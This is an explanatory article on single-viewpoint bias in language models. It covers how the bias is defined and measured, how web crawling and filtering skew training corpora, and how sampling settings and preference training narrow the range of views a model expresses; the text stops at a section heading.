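# Single-viewpoint bias in language models trained on web text, and how it is measured

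## What single-viewpoint bias means

Single-viewpoint bias is a language model's tendency to express only one viewpoint, or very few, on a question where people hold more. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and many people use them to write essays, posts and letters about public issues.

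For *IssueBench* (2026), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 1,000 writing requests on each of 212 issues. They ran the test in November 2024 and took the wordings from real users, who had asked for anything from an academic essay to a rap or a spy film. On "the use of gender-inclusive language", an issue on which Americans disagree, the texts repeatedly favoured such language, although the requests didn't call for support or opposition. The issue ranked among the five on which texts that mention only the good side were most dominant. The model was more balanced on some other contested issues. On the ethics of abortion, for example, it almost always produced neutral or ambivalent texts.

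Models from 2026 differ in how often they take one side. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in Swedish before that year's election. OpenAI's current chat model wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of 107 policy proposals, while xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. Some of that support probably comes from the wording of the prompts, since a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro" already favors one side. The researchers had also not finished checking their automatic labels against human ones.

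### Leaning, narrowing and leaving people out

A made-up question helps to keep the terms apart. Should 16-year-olds have the vote? Suppose the residents of a town hold three positions:

- A, keep the voting age at 18: 70%
- B, let 16-year-olds vote in local elections only: 20%
- C, let them vote in all elections: 10%

A viewpoint is a position on a contested question together with the reasons people offer for it. Two residents may both support letting 16-year-olds vote, one because 16-year-olds pay tax on their wages and the other because the habit of voting forms early. They have the same position but different viewpoints. Stance is coarser than position, since it is only whether a text is for an issue, against it or neutral. A test that records only stance would not distinguish the two residents. Slant is the direction in which a model's typical answer leans.

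A model's slant is separate from how varied its answers are. If 100 of its answers split 10/20/70 across A, B and C, they are exactly as varied as the residents' 70/20/10 split but lean the opposite way. A model that always recommends B, the compromise, leans toward neither end, but its answers leave out the positions of 80% of the residents. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes a common framework for evaluating models, also treats a model's central position and the span of its outputs as separate properties.

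Leaving out the views of particular people is a different fault. Suppose half of the town's residents are younger and split 50/30/20, while the older half split 90/10/0. The average is still 70/20/10. A model whose answers split 75/25/0 looks nearly right against the town as a whole, with only ten answers in a hundred on the wrong position, but everyone whose position is missing is young. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, a 2023 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), described this fault in some models of the time, which often expressed the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresented other groups.

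### The names researchers use

"Single-viewpoint bias" is a description. It is not a settled technical term, and the relevant research goes under several other names, which overlap without being synonyms:

- Issue bias, in the usage of Röttger and colleagues, is a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on a particular issue. It concerns direction, one issue at a time. They separate it from political bias, which one can establish only by comparing the stances with those of parties or voters.
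- Generative monoculture is a narrowing relative to training data. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, choose an attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and compare its spread in human texts with its spread in the model's texts. Monoculture is present when the model's spread is smaller, for example when a book with mixed reviews gets only praise.
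- Homogenisation is the broadest label. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) applies it to any loss of diversity in a model's outputs, whether in opinions, stories or computer code, and links it to "mode collapse", an older term from image generation.
- Lack of pluralism is a failure to represent the different views that people hold. This is the only one of the four names that brings in people by definition.

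Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out in *Narrowing the Horizon* that homogenisation studies measure how much variety has been lost but seldom show which perspectives remain. Pluralism studies identify whose opinions a model reflects, but they tend to measure its leaning rather than the breadth of what it brings up. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, list other names for the flattening of human perspectives, including "artificial hivemind" and "distributional gap". "Algorithmic monoculture", by contrast, usually means that many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm for their decisions.

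### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers first train a model to predict text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Given the opening of a letter to a newspaper about the voting age, a base model continues the letter in one of the ways such letters tend to go. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on human or automated preferences between answers, which turns it into an assistant that responds to requests.

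In ordinary use, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, the software draws one at random using those probabilities, and the process repeats, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Researchers therefore send one prompt many times and study the whole set of answers, which is called sampling. Small sets can mislead, because even a model that reproduced the town's 70/20/10 split perfectly would fail to produce C in ten samples about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

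Large sets of answers are hard to compare by hand, and Bruinsma and colleagues had more than 146,000. One common tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Another is the judge model, a language model that labels or scores other models' outputs, for instance by sorting essays into "only pro", "neutral" and "only con".

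### Overton, distributional and steerable pluralism

It isn't obvious what a model should do instead of expressing a single viewpoint. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three different standards, and much of the later literature uses its terms.

Overton pluralism means that a response includes all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The set of these answers is the question's Overton window, named after the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

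A model has distributional pluralism if, over many samples, it gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. In symbols, P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x), where x is the question, y is an answer, M is the model and H is the population.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to express a viewpoint faithfully on request. The user may specify the viewpoint by naming a value, a school of thought or a group of people.

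Three hypothetical models show how much these standards differ. Each receives the voting-age question 100 times as written, then 100 times with an instruction to argue for C.

| Model | Plain question | Instruction to argue for C | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surveyor | 100 overviews, each giving A, B and C with their reasons | 100 overviews | Overton only |
| The mirror | 70 answers for A alone, 20 for B alone, 10 for C alone | The same 70/20/10 split | Distributional only |
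| The advocate | 100 answers for A alone | 100 answers for C alone | Steerable only |

The surveyor gives every reader the full range of views. It fails the distributional standard because its answers never take a side, whereas every resident does. It also fails the steerable standard because a campaigner who needs a speech for C gets an overview. The mirror's answers match the distribution of views in the town exactly. But most of its readers ask only once, and 70 in 100 of those see only the case for A. The campaigner gets a speech for C one time in ten. The advocate writes the speech the campaigner needs and would do the same for someone who wanted A or B, but it gives only the majority's view to anyone who doesn't specify a side.

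Whether the mirror passes depends on whether a researcher scores its answers individually or as a pool. Its 100 answers together contain all three positions, and Sorensen and colleagues allow a set of responses to count as Overton-pluralistic. The verdict on the surveyor depends on how much support an answer needs to count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest setting a minimum. If it were 15%, C would drop out of the window and an overview of A and B would be complete.

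Models can do well by one standard of pluralism and badly by another. Majer and colleagues compared book reviews by people with reviews by several models, including GPT-4.1 mini. Some models covered nearly the full range of perspectives, but the rarer perspectives appeared much less often than in the human reviews. Post-training may trade one kind of pluralism for another. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 analysis, it makes separate answers more alike but also longer, so that one answer contains what a base model would have spread over several. This would lower a model's score for variety between answers and raise its score for coverage within an answer.

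Which of the three standards is right depends on the use. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the Overton kind for advice, the steerable kind for customised writing and the distributional kind for simulating survey respondents. An Overton model can create false balance if the window is too wide, a steerable model can stereotype young people if it treats them all as one type when told to "answer as a young person", and a distributional model can repeat harmful opinions if enough people hold them.

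### Narrow compared with whom

A human reference is the named group of people, or body of human text, with which one compares a model's output. The choice of reference can change the result. If a model's answers on the voting age split 90/10/0, they are narrower than the whole town's and slant toward A, but they match the older half's exactly.

Calling a model "too narrow" has no definite meaning without a baseline for comparison. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that every claim of excessive agreement is relative to a baseline the analyst chose, and that a human baseline commits the analyst to a particular population and notion of human diversity. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that the kind of difference also matters, since a set of answers can vary widely in vocabulary and still convey one meaning.

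Studies compare models against very different references. Some use opinion surveys. Wu and colleagues used human book reviews that were probably part of the training data. Peter and colleagues compared post-trained models with the base models they were built from, so their reference is machine-generated text. They defend this choice as conservative because a base model already compresses a filtered record of human knowledge. Such a comparison shows what post-training removed, but not how far the model is from any actual public.

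A model can match a well-chosen reference overall and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) demonstrate this in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with a hypothetical two-option question, and the same error can occur in the town example. Suppose a model answers 90/10/0 when told to respond as a younger resident and 50/30/20 when told to respond as an older one. It has swapped the two groups' answers, but the average still matches the town's 70/20/10 exactly.

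### When narrow output is right

If a question has one correct answer, a model that gives it in every sample has no bias to correct. An example is the year Austria lowered its voting age to 16, which was 2007. Sorensen and colleagues apply the Overton window only to questions without an established answer. They call an answer correct if people can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people across different backgrounds would agree with it.

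Other one-sided answers reflect shared moral judgement. Röttger and colleagues tested models on 212 issues, 25 of which concern crimes or hateful ideologies. GPT-4o-mini wrote most one-sidedly against domestic violence, the Holocaust, racial discrimination, sexual coercion and racism. The researchers count this as alignment with a social consensus, and few users would want a balanced essay on domestic violence.

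Most of a population may also hold the same view. If 97% of the town held A, a distributionally pluralistic model would argue for A in 97 answers out of 100, and a more even spread would misrepresent the residents' views. Wu and Bodhwani add that variety is weak evidence of pluralism, because a model's varied answers can include positions that nobody in the population holds. In tasks with a clear measure of quality, less variety may be the goal. Wu and colleagues found that models' solutions to programming problems were less varied than human ones partly because more of them were correct and efficient.

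Many political issues have both settled and contested parts. One example is "the reduction of carbon emissions", another of the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini's texts were most uniformly favourable. It is settled that these emissions warm the planet, but people still disagree about how fast to cut them and at whose expense. A single stance label for a whole essay cannot show whether the essay is one-sided about the science, which is justified, or about the policy, which is not.

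## How web text becomes a skewed training corpus

A base model learns from text its developers collect, mostly from the web. Suppose someone thinks 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote in all elections. Their view reaches a model only if they put it online, a crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages) finds the page, and the developers' filters keep it. Some people's views are less likely than others' to make it through each of these steps.

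### Who writes the web

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument that size doesn't guarantee diversity, even in a corpus that covers much of the web. Internet access is uneven, young people and people in rich countries post more than others, and harassment drives some people off platforms where others keep writing. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2 (2019) from pages that Reddit users linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29.

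If 1% of online documents express a view, then on average 1% of the documents in a random sample will express it, whatever the sample's size. A larger sample is more likely to include the view at all. A random sample of 100 documents misses it 37% of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power), while a sample of 1,000 misses it about once in 23,000 times. So a bigger corpus helps a model express a rare view on request, but it doesn't make the model's default answers more proportionate.

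Few web pages include information about their authors, so it is hard to check whose writing a corpus contains. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) therefore collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had an "about" page. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, the most common jobs were in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. Most of the sites whose country the researchers could identify came from the United States or the United Kingdom. The sample leaves out people who write only on forums and social media, so it represents site owners better than it represents everyone who posts online.

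### What the crawler copies

Many training corpora start from the free archive published by Common Crawl, a nonprofit. At least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of it. The November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, but the crawler can't visit every page, so it gives priority to sites near the centre of the web's network of links. It ranks a national newspaper with thousands of incoming links well ahead of a personal blog with two.

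The crawler also skips sites whose owners opt out through a file called robots.txt, which changes the mix of sources. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, tracked state-owned and state-funded news outlets in FineWeb, an open English corpus drawn from crawls between 2013 and 2025. From late 2024, the number of pages from the editorially independent ones, such as public broadcasters, fell several-fold as publishers opted out, while the number from government-controlled outlets changed far less.

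English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the archive's July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.3% for Turkish and 0.7% each for Persian and Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of pages in an earlier crawl with its share of the world's speakers. The last column of the table here divides the page share by the speaker share.

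| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Arabic has about a thirteenth as many pages per speaker as English, while German and Japanese have more than English does.

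Estimates of English's share of the web vary with the counting method. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) estimates that only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites are in English, using software designed to account for sites that exist in several languages. That may be a better estimate for the web people visit, but models learn from the pages the crawler saved.

In the smallest languages, a whole month of crawled news can come from one publisher. *Infini-News* (2026), which covers Common Crawl's separate news archive, describes such months and others in which the crawler found no publisher.

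Even English web text comes largely from a few countries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports the server locations of 175,000 pages from C4, which Google built from the April 2019 crawl. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where a page was written, since many site owners rent servers in other countries.

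### What the filters remove

Raw crawls are full of menus, spam and broken sentences, so developers throw most of the text away. C4 kept 365 million of 1.1 billion English documents. One of its filters deleted every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, so a careful essay on sex education could be removed for a single word, whatever its argument. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter disproportionately removed African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. By their totals, it removed about 8% of the documents that had survived the other filters but 21% of the text, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a banned word.

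Quality filters can skew a corpus more subtly. Many score a page by its resemblance to text that the developers consider good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among professional news articles, higher scores did not correspond to greater factual reliability.

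Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on the websites in their study. The rules DeepMind used for its Gopher model, which check length, repetition and symbols, removed 47% of pages from one group of fashion sites and 19% from law sites. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Some quality classifiers also selected pages largely by topic. Language-identification software treats each page as being in one language, so it could discard English pages from countries where people mix English with other languages.

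Later corpora rely on similar steps. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's filters block adult sites, keep pages that score at least 0.65 as English, and then apply rules such as dropping a document if two thirds or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. This leaves 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version, keeps 1.3 trillion of them, under 9%, using a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. *SmolLM2* (2025) contrasts FineWeb-Edu's educational material with the more conversational styles of DCLM, another filtered corpus. A view that people mostly express in forum arguments probably has a better chance of being included in DCLM than in FineWeb-Edu.

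*Data Caricatures* (2025) evaluated 16 filters. In some of them, a language model judges quality directly, so one model's preferences help select the next model's training text. Filters also vary widely in how much they remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested filters meant to reduce harmful content and found that classifiers removed under 1% of the material, while methods based on similarity between documents removed 11% to 45%. Most of the harmful sentences survived quality filtering.

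These audits show that filters remove some subjects and some people's writing more than others. None of them sorted pages by their position on a contested question. The effect on any particular debate depends on whether the people whose writing is removed more often also hold different views.

### How the losses multiply

Suppose a group makes up 30% of a population and writes half as much per person as everyone else. The filters keep 60% of its pages and 80% of everyone else's.

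- After writing, the group has produced 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 units of text and the rest 0.70 × 1 = 0.70. The group's share is 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%.
- After filtering, 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 units remain from the group and 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 from the rest. The group's share is now 0.09 / 0.65, or about 14%.

Neither gap is extreme, but together they cut the group's share by more than half, to 14%. Collecting ten times as much text in the same way would not change that share.

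Duplicates can widen the gap further. FineWeb's developers removed copies within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus many times. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Removing copies across the whole collection would leave 58 million. In the example, if each of the majority's pages appeared twice and each of the group's appeared once, the group's share would drop to about 7%.

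### Left- and right-leaning text

Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for OLMo 2, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) could compare the model's politics with those of its corpus in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They drew random samples of about 300,000 documents from Dolma, the main pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from Dolmino, the more heavily filtered text used in the last part of pretraining. They also took about 193,000 of the example conversations used in post-training and all 314,000 English documents in the preference data. To check whether sample size affected the results, they drew 100,000 and then 200,000 documents from Dolma, and the left-leaning share barely changed, from 4.1% to 4.3%.

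A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. Most neutral documents had nothing to do with politics.

| Training stage | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Dolma) | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Late pretraining (Dolmino) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Example answers | 1.5 | 0.12 | 11.8 |
| Preferences | 1.8 | 0.29 | 6.3 |

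Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also came from different kinds of site. Among the main sources in Dolma, established news outlets supplied 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones. *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the largest on the left. Blogs supplied 17% of right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones. In Dolmino, news outlets supplied only 1% of right-leaning text, and the other right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. A model's training data could therefore include a lot of polished journalism from the left but mostly amateur or fringe writing from the right.

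Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 4,434 American news articles that people had rated. Its macro-F1 score, an average over the three labels that accounts for both missed and false cases, was 71%. About a third of the articles it called left-leaning were not. It mislabelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left and 5.5% as right, a ratio of 2.6 to 1, which is close to the 2.8 to 1 in Dolma. If many of the labelled web documents were really neutral, the classifier's errors alone could produce much of the apparent skew.

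The researchers also measured the skew without the classifier. They counted documents from news outlets whose political leaning had been rated by people, then weighted the counts to correct for most of the rated outlets leaning left. Left-leaning outlets still made up 59% of the weighted total in Dolma and 65% in Dolmino. This supports the classifier's finding of a left skew but suggests the skew is smaller, at least for news.

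Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances of documents and models on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and the environment. A corpus's score on an issue is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. In Dolma, 12% of political documents supported environmental protection and 1% opposed it, for a score of about 0.85. To score the models, the researchers gave each one 239 statements from European voting advice websites, repeating each statement 2,160 times in varied wordings.

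The correlation between corpus and model ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 across OLMo 2's training stages. It was 0.82 for Falcon 2 and 0.63 for Pythia, two other models with public data. The average was 0.87.

These correlations are high, but each is calculated from only eight points. If the points are independent, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.98. The classifier that identified stances in the documents had a macro-F1 of 65% and performed worse than the one that identified leaning.

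The correlation can't show that a particular corpus caused a model's stances either. Dolma's scores correlate at 0.99 with those of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. OLMo 2's stances must therefore correlate at about 0.8 or more with the Pile too, though OLMo 2 wasn't trained on it. Any corpus with the web's usual politics would match the model's stances nearly as well. Ceron and colleagues also say that the result doesn't establish causation.

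Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so it could be perfect even if a model took the same side as its corpus on every issue but much more strongly. About 27% of the political documents in Dolma lean right, so a model that reproduced the mix would lean right in roughly one political text in four. The corpus may explain why a model leans left, but not why it would almost never argue the other side. The scarcity of right-leaning text in the post-training data might contribute to that.

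### State media and the question of cause

To show that text changes the views in a model's output, researchers have to add the text to its training data and test how the output changes. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test as part of six linked studies, mostly about China.

A search of CulturaX, an open multilingual web corpus, for five-word sequences from Chinese state-coordinated media matched about 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%. That is 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%. Commercial models were evidently trained on such text too, since they completed distinctive state media phrases 3% to 10% of the time when given the first half.

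In an experiment, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the new model's answers to Chinese prompts about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

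Commercial models behaved as this result would predict. Nine human judges, who did not know which model feature was being tested, compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, an account of the study, gives a figure of 52.8% for questions about other countries, so a generally warmer tone in Chinese explains little of the gap. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to a government in its country's main language where press freedom was low. These audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the core studies on newer models and found the same patterns, with more memorisation of state media phrases.

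The experiment shows that state media can change a model's behaviour, but not how much it contributes to a commercial model's behaviour. Training on a concentrated batch of one kind of text late in the process differs from training on the same text scattered through trillions of tokens. Governments that control the press also suppress criticism, so the cross-country comparison can't separate the effect of the articles they publish from the effect of the criticism they suppress.

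State media made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025. Li and colleagues found that the share of state media pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of this rise depends on classification, because they applied 2025 labels to every year, and the US government's own broadcasters had just been reclassified as government-controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media make up far more of the text in small languages, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. In both languages, more than half of those pages come from government-controlled outlets. Norwegian Nynorsk has a similar share of state media to Belarusian, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasting.

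The GDELT Project's *How Two LLMs See The Biden, Trump, Putin and Zelenskyy's Administrations*, a blog post from a group that monitors world news, presents answers from two unnamed models and concludes that both portray Putin's administration as capable and Zelenskyy's as inept. From these outputs alone, the group infers that the opinion probably comes from the web data the two companies share, since competitors are unlikely to have both built it in.

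The argument has several gaps. The post gives only one answer per question, so readers can't tell how typical each answer is. The answers are also less alike than the conclusion implies, since the second model's description of Putin's administration mentions human rights abuses and restrictions on free expression. Even without a deliberate decision by both companies, the similarity could come from an accidental effect of post-training or from one company's use of text from the other's model. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* shows why such causes are hard to separate, because a developer's region affects its training data, choice of languages and moderation policies all at once. Shared web data is a reasonable guess about the two models, but nobody at GDELT examined that data or changed it to see whether the answers changed.

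### When models write the web

Some of the text in new crawls comes from earlier models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detection errors. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and lowest, at 11.6%, on the most central ones. These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model revised, so they overstate how much of the web expresses viewpoints that originated in model output.

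This creates a loop in which models learn from pages that other models wrote. A toy version shows how the loop could eliminate rare views. Suppose 1% of documents express a view, and a model trains on 100 documents drawn at random. As before, the sample misses the view 37% of the time. The model reproduces the mix in its sample exactly, the next model trains on 100 of its outputs drawn at random, and so on. The chance that the view has vanished rises to 53% after two rounds and passes 80% after ten. Once gone, it can't return, because nothing in the loop produces it. Real corpora have billions of documents, so chance alone wouldn't remove a view this common, but it could remove much rarer ones. A model that already favours common answers would speed up the loss.

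In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. The models first lost rare content and later produced degraded text. The researchers called this model collapse. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text in every round.

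Critics objected that people don't delete the old web each time a new model appears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), let human and machine text accumulate instead, and the collapse didn't occur. They proved why in a simple statistical model. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replaces the previous round's, but it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times its first-round value if the data accumulates. Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, though publishers who opt out of crawling remove human text from new crawls. The proof also concerns average error, and a model with a low average error can still underrepresent a rare view.

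Having several different models in the training loop may also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. After each round, they pooled the models' outputs and divided them among the models as new training data. A single model did best over the first few rounds because it started with all the text. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average, and a single model deteriorated faster if it was larger. Diversity still helped when the researchers mixed 10% of the original text back in. However, they measured success by how well the models predicted human-written Wikipedia text, and they split that text at random, so the experiment does not directly show whether models with different political views would preserve those views.

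Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) argues that readers' reliance on AI can narrow public knowledge even if models don't get worse. If AI answers are easier to get than other sources but concentrate on common ideas, people who rely on them see fewer unusual ideas, come to underestimate their value, and then look for them even less. In Peterson's simulation, a 20% discount on AI content left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. The outcome depends on how well people recognise the value of unusual ideas, since those who do will make the effort to find them. The argument also assumes that AI answers are narrower than the alternatives, which researchers have since tested by counting the distinct claims in model answers and in web search results.

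## How training and sampling narrow the range of views

A skewed corpus doesn't by itself explain why a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Suppose the letters about the voting age in a corpus split 70/20/10 across the town's three positions, A (keep it at 18), B (lower it for local elections) and C (lower it for all elections). Pretraining penalizes the model by −log q at each step, where q is the probability it gave to the text that came next. If a single word reveals a letter's position, the average penalty at that word is lowest, at 0.80, when the model's probabilities are also 70/20/10, and rises to 0.97 at 90/5/5. If the model gave B and C no probability, the average penalty would be infinite, because those positions make up 30% of the letters. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce both the majority and minority views in the corpus.

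*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves a version of this for models that are good but not perfect predictors. The proof uses the match rate, which is how often two answers to the same prompt match. For the letters, that is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The model's match rate can differ from this by at most the square root of its excess penalty, which is its penalty minus the lowest possible penalty. With an excess of 0.01, two of the model's answers would match between 44% and 64% of the time. If a model always chose A, its answers would match 100% of the time, so it can't be a good predictor of these letters.

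The result applies to one context at a time. If a prompt resembles the opening of a government leaflet, the corpus texts that follow such openings may nearly all agree, even though the letters don't. Real models also make errors, which can make their output less varied or more varied than the corpus. But sampling and post-training give general reasons for a view found in 70% of texts to appear in 95% of outputs, while prediction alone does not.

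### Temperature and truncation

The software that runs a model can adjust its probabilities before drawing each token. The main setting is the temperature, T, which replaces each probability p_i with

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Dividing by the sum over all possible next tokens makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature favours the tokens that were already likely. This example again assumes that one token decides the viewpoint. At T = 0.5, the formula squares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to give 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives about 91%, 7% and 2%.

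Top-p truncation removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total reaches p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, A and B reach the threshold, so C is removed.

| Setting | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 52 | 28 | 20 |
| T = 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| T = 0.5 | 91 | 7 | 2 |
| T close to 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
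| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 89 | 11 | 0 |

The settings in the last row come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). If the software applies the temperature first, even a model that had learned the letters perfectly would never produce C at these settings.

In a real answer, the viewpoint emerges over many tokens. A letter for C may open with the same words as a letter for A, and truncation can't remove one and keep the other until their wording differs. But small losses add up over a long text. If truncation removed 10% of the remaining acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% would be left.

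Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for this narrowing. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the next-token probabilities of 14 models. Typically, a few acceptable tokens had most of the probability, and the other acceptable ones were scattered among nonsensical ones far down the ranking. A higher temperature therefore adds nonsense along with rare but valid answers. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. The paper also reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that raising the temperature restored less variety when the prompt used a full chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

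Sampling settings can't explain why assistants vary less than base models, though, because the difference remains when researchers sample both at the same settings.

### How rewards concentrate answers

Post-training usually starts with example answers, which the model learns to predict in the same way as web text. If the examples lack variety, the model's output will too. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a story cliché involving a lighthouse and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

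Developers then often train the model on preferences. People or judge models compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over the answers of π, the model in training. The KL term measures how far π's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets the price of moving them. (In practice the starting point is usually a model that has already learned from example answers.)

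At the optimum, r − β log(π/π_base) is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for the others, shifting some probability to that answer would improve the total. Rearranging gives the solution:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose A earns a reward of 1, B and C earn 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies A's base probability of 0.7 by e², about 7.4, and leaves B and C at 0.2 and 0.1. After rescaling, A has 94.5%, B 3.7% and C 1.8%. The formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero, but the chance that ten samples all miss C rises from 35% to 83%.

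Halving β to 0.25 raises A's share to 99%. With no penalty, the best strategy is to give A every time, however small its advantage. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. If all three answers earned the same reward, the penalty would keep the split at 70/20/10. So how much the range of views narrows depends on β and on whether some viewpoints earn higher rewards than others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that doesn't need a separate reward model, aims at the same solution.

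### Why the majority view might earn more

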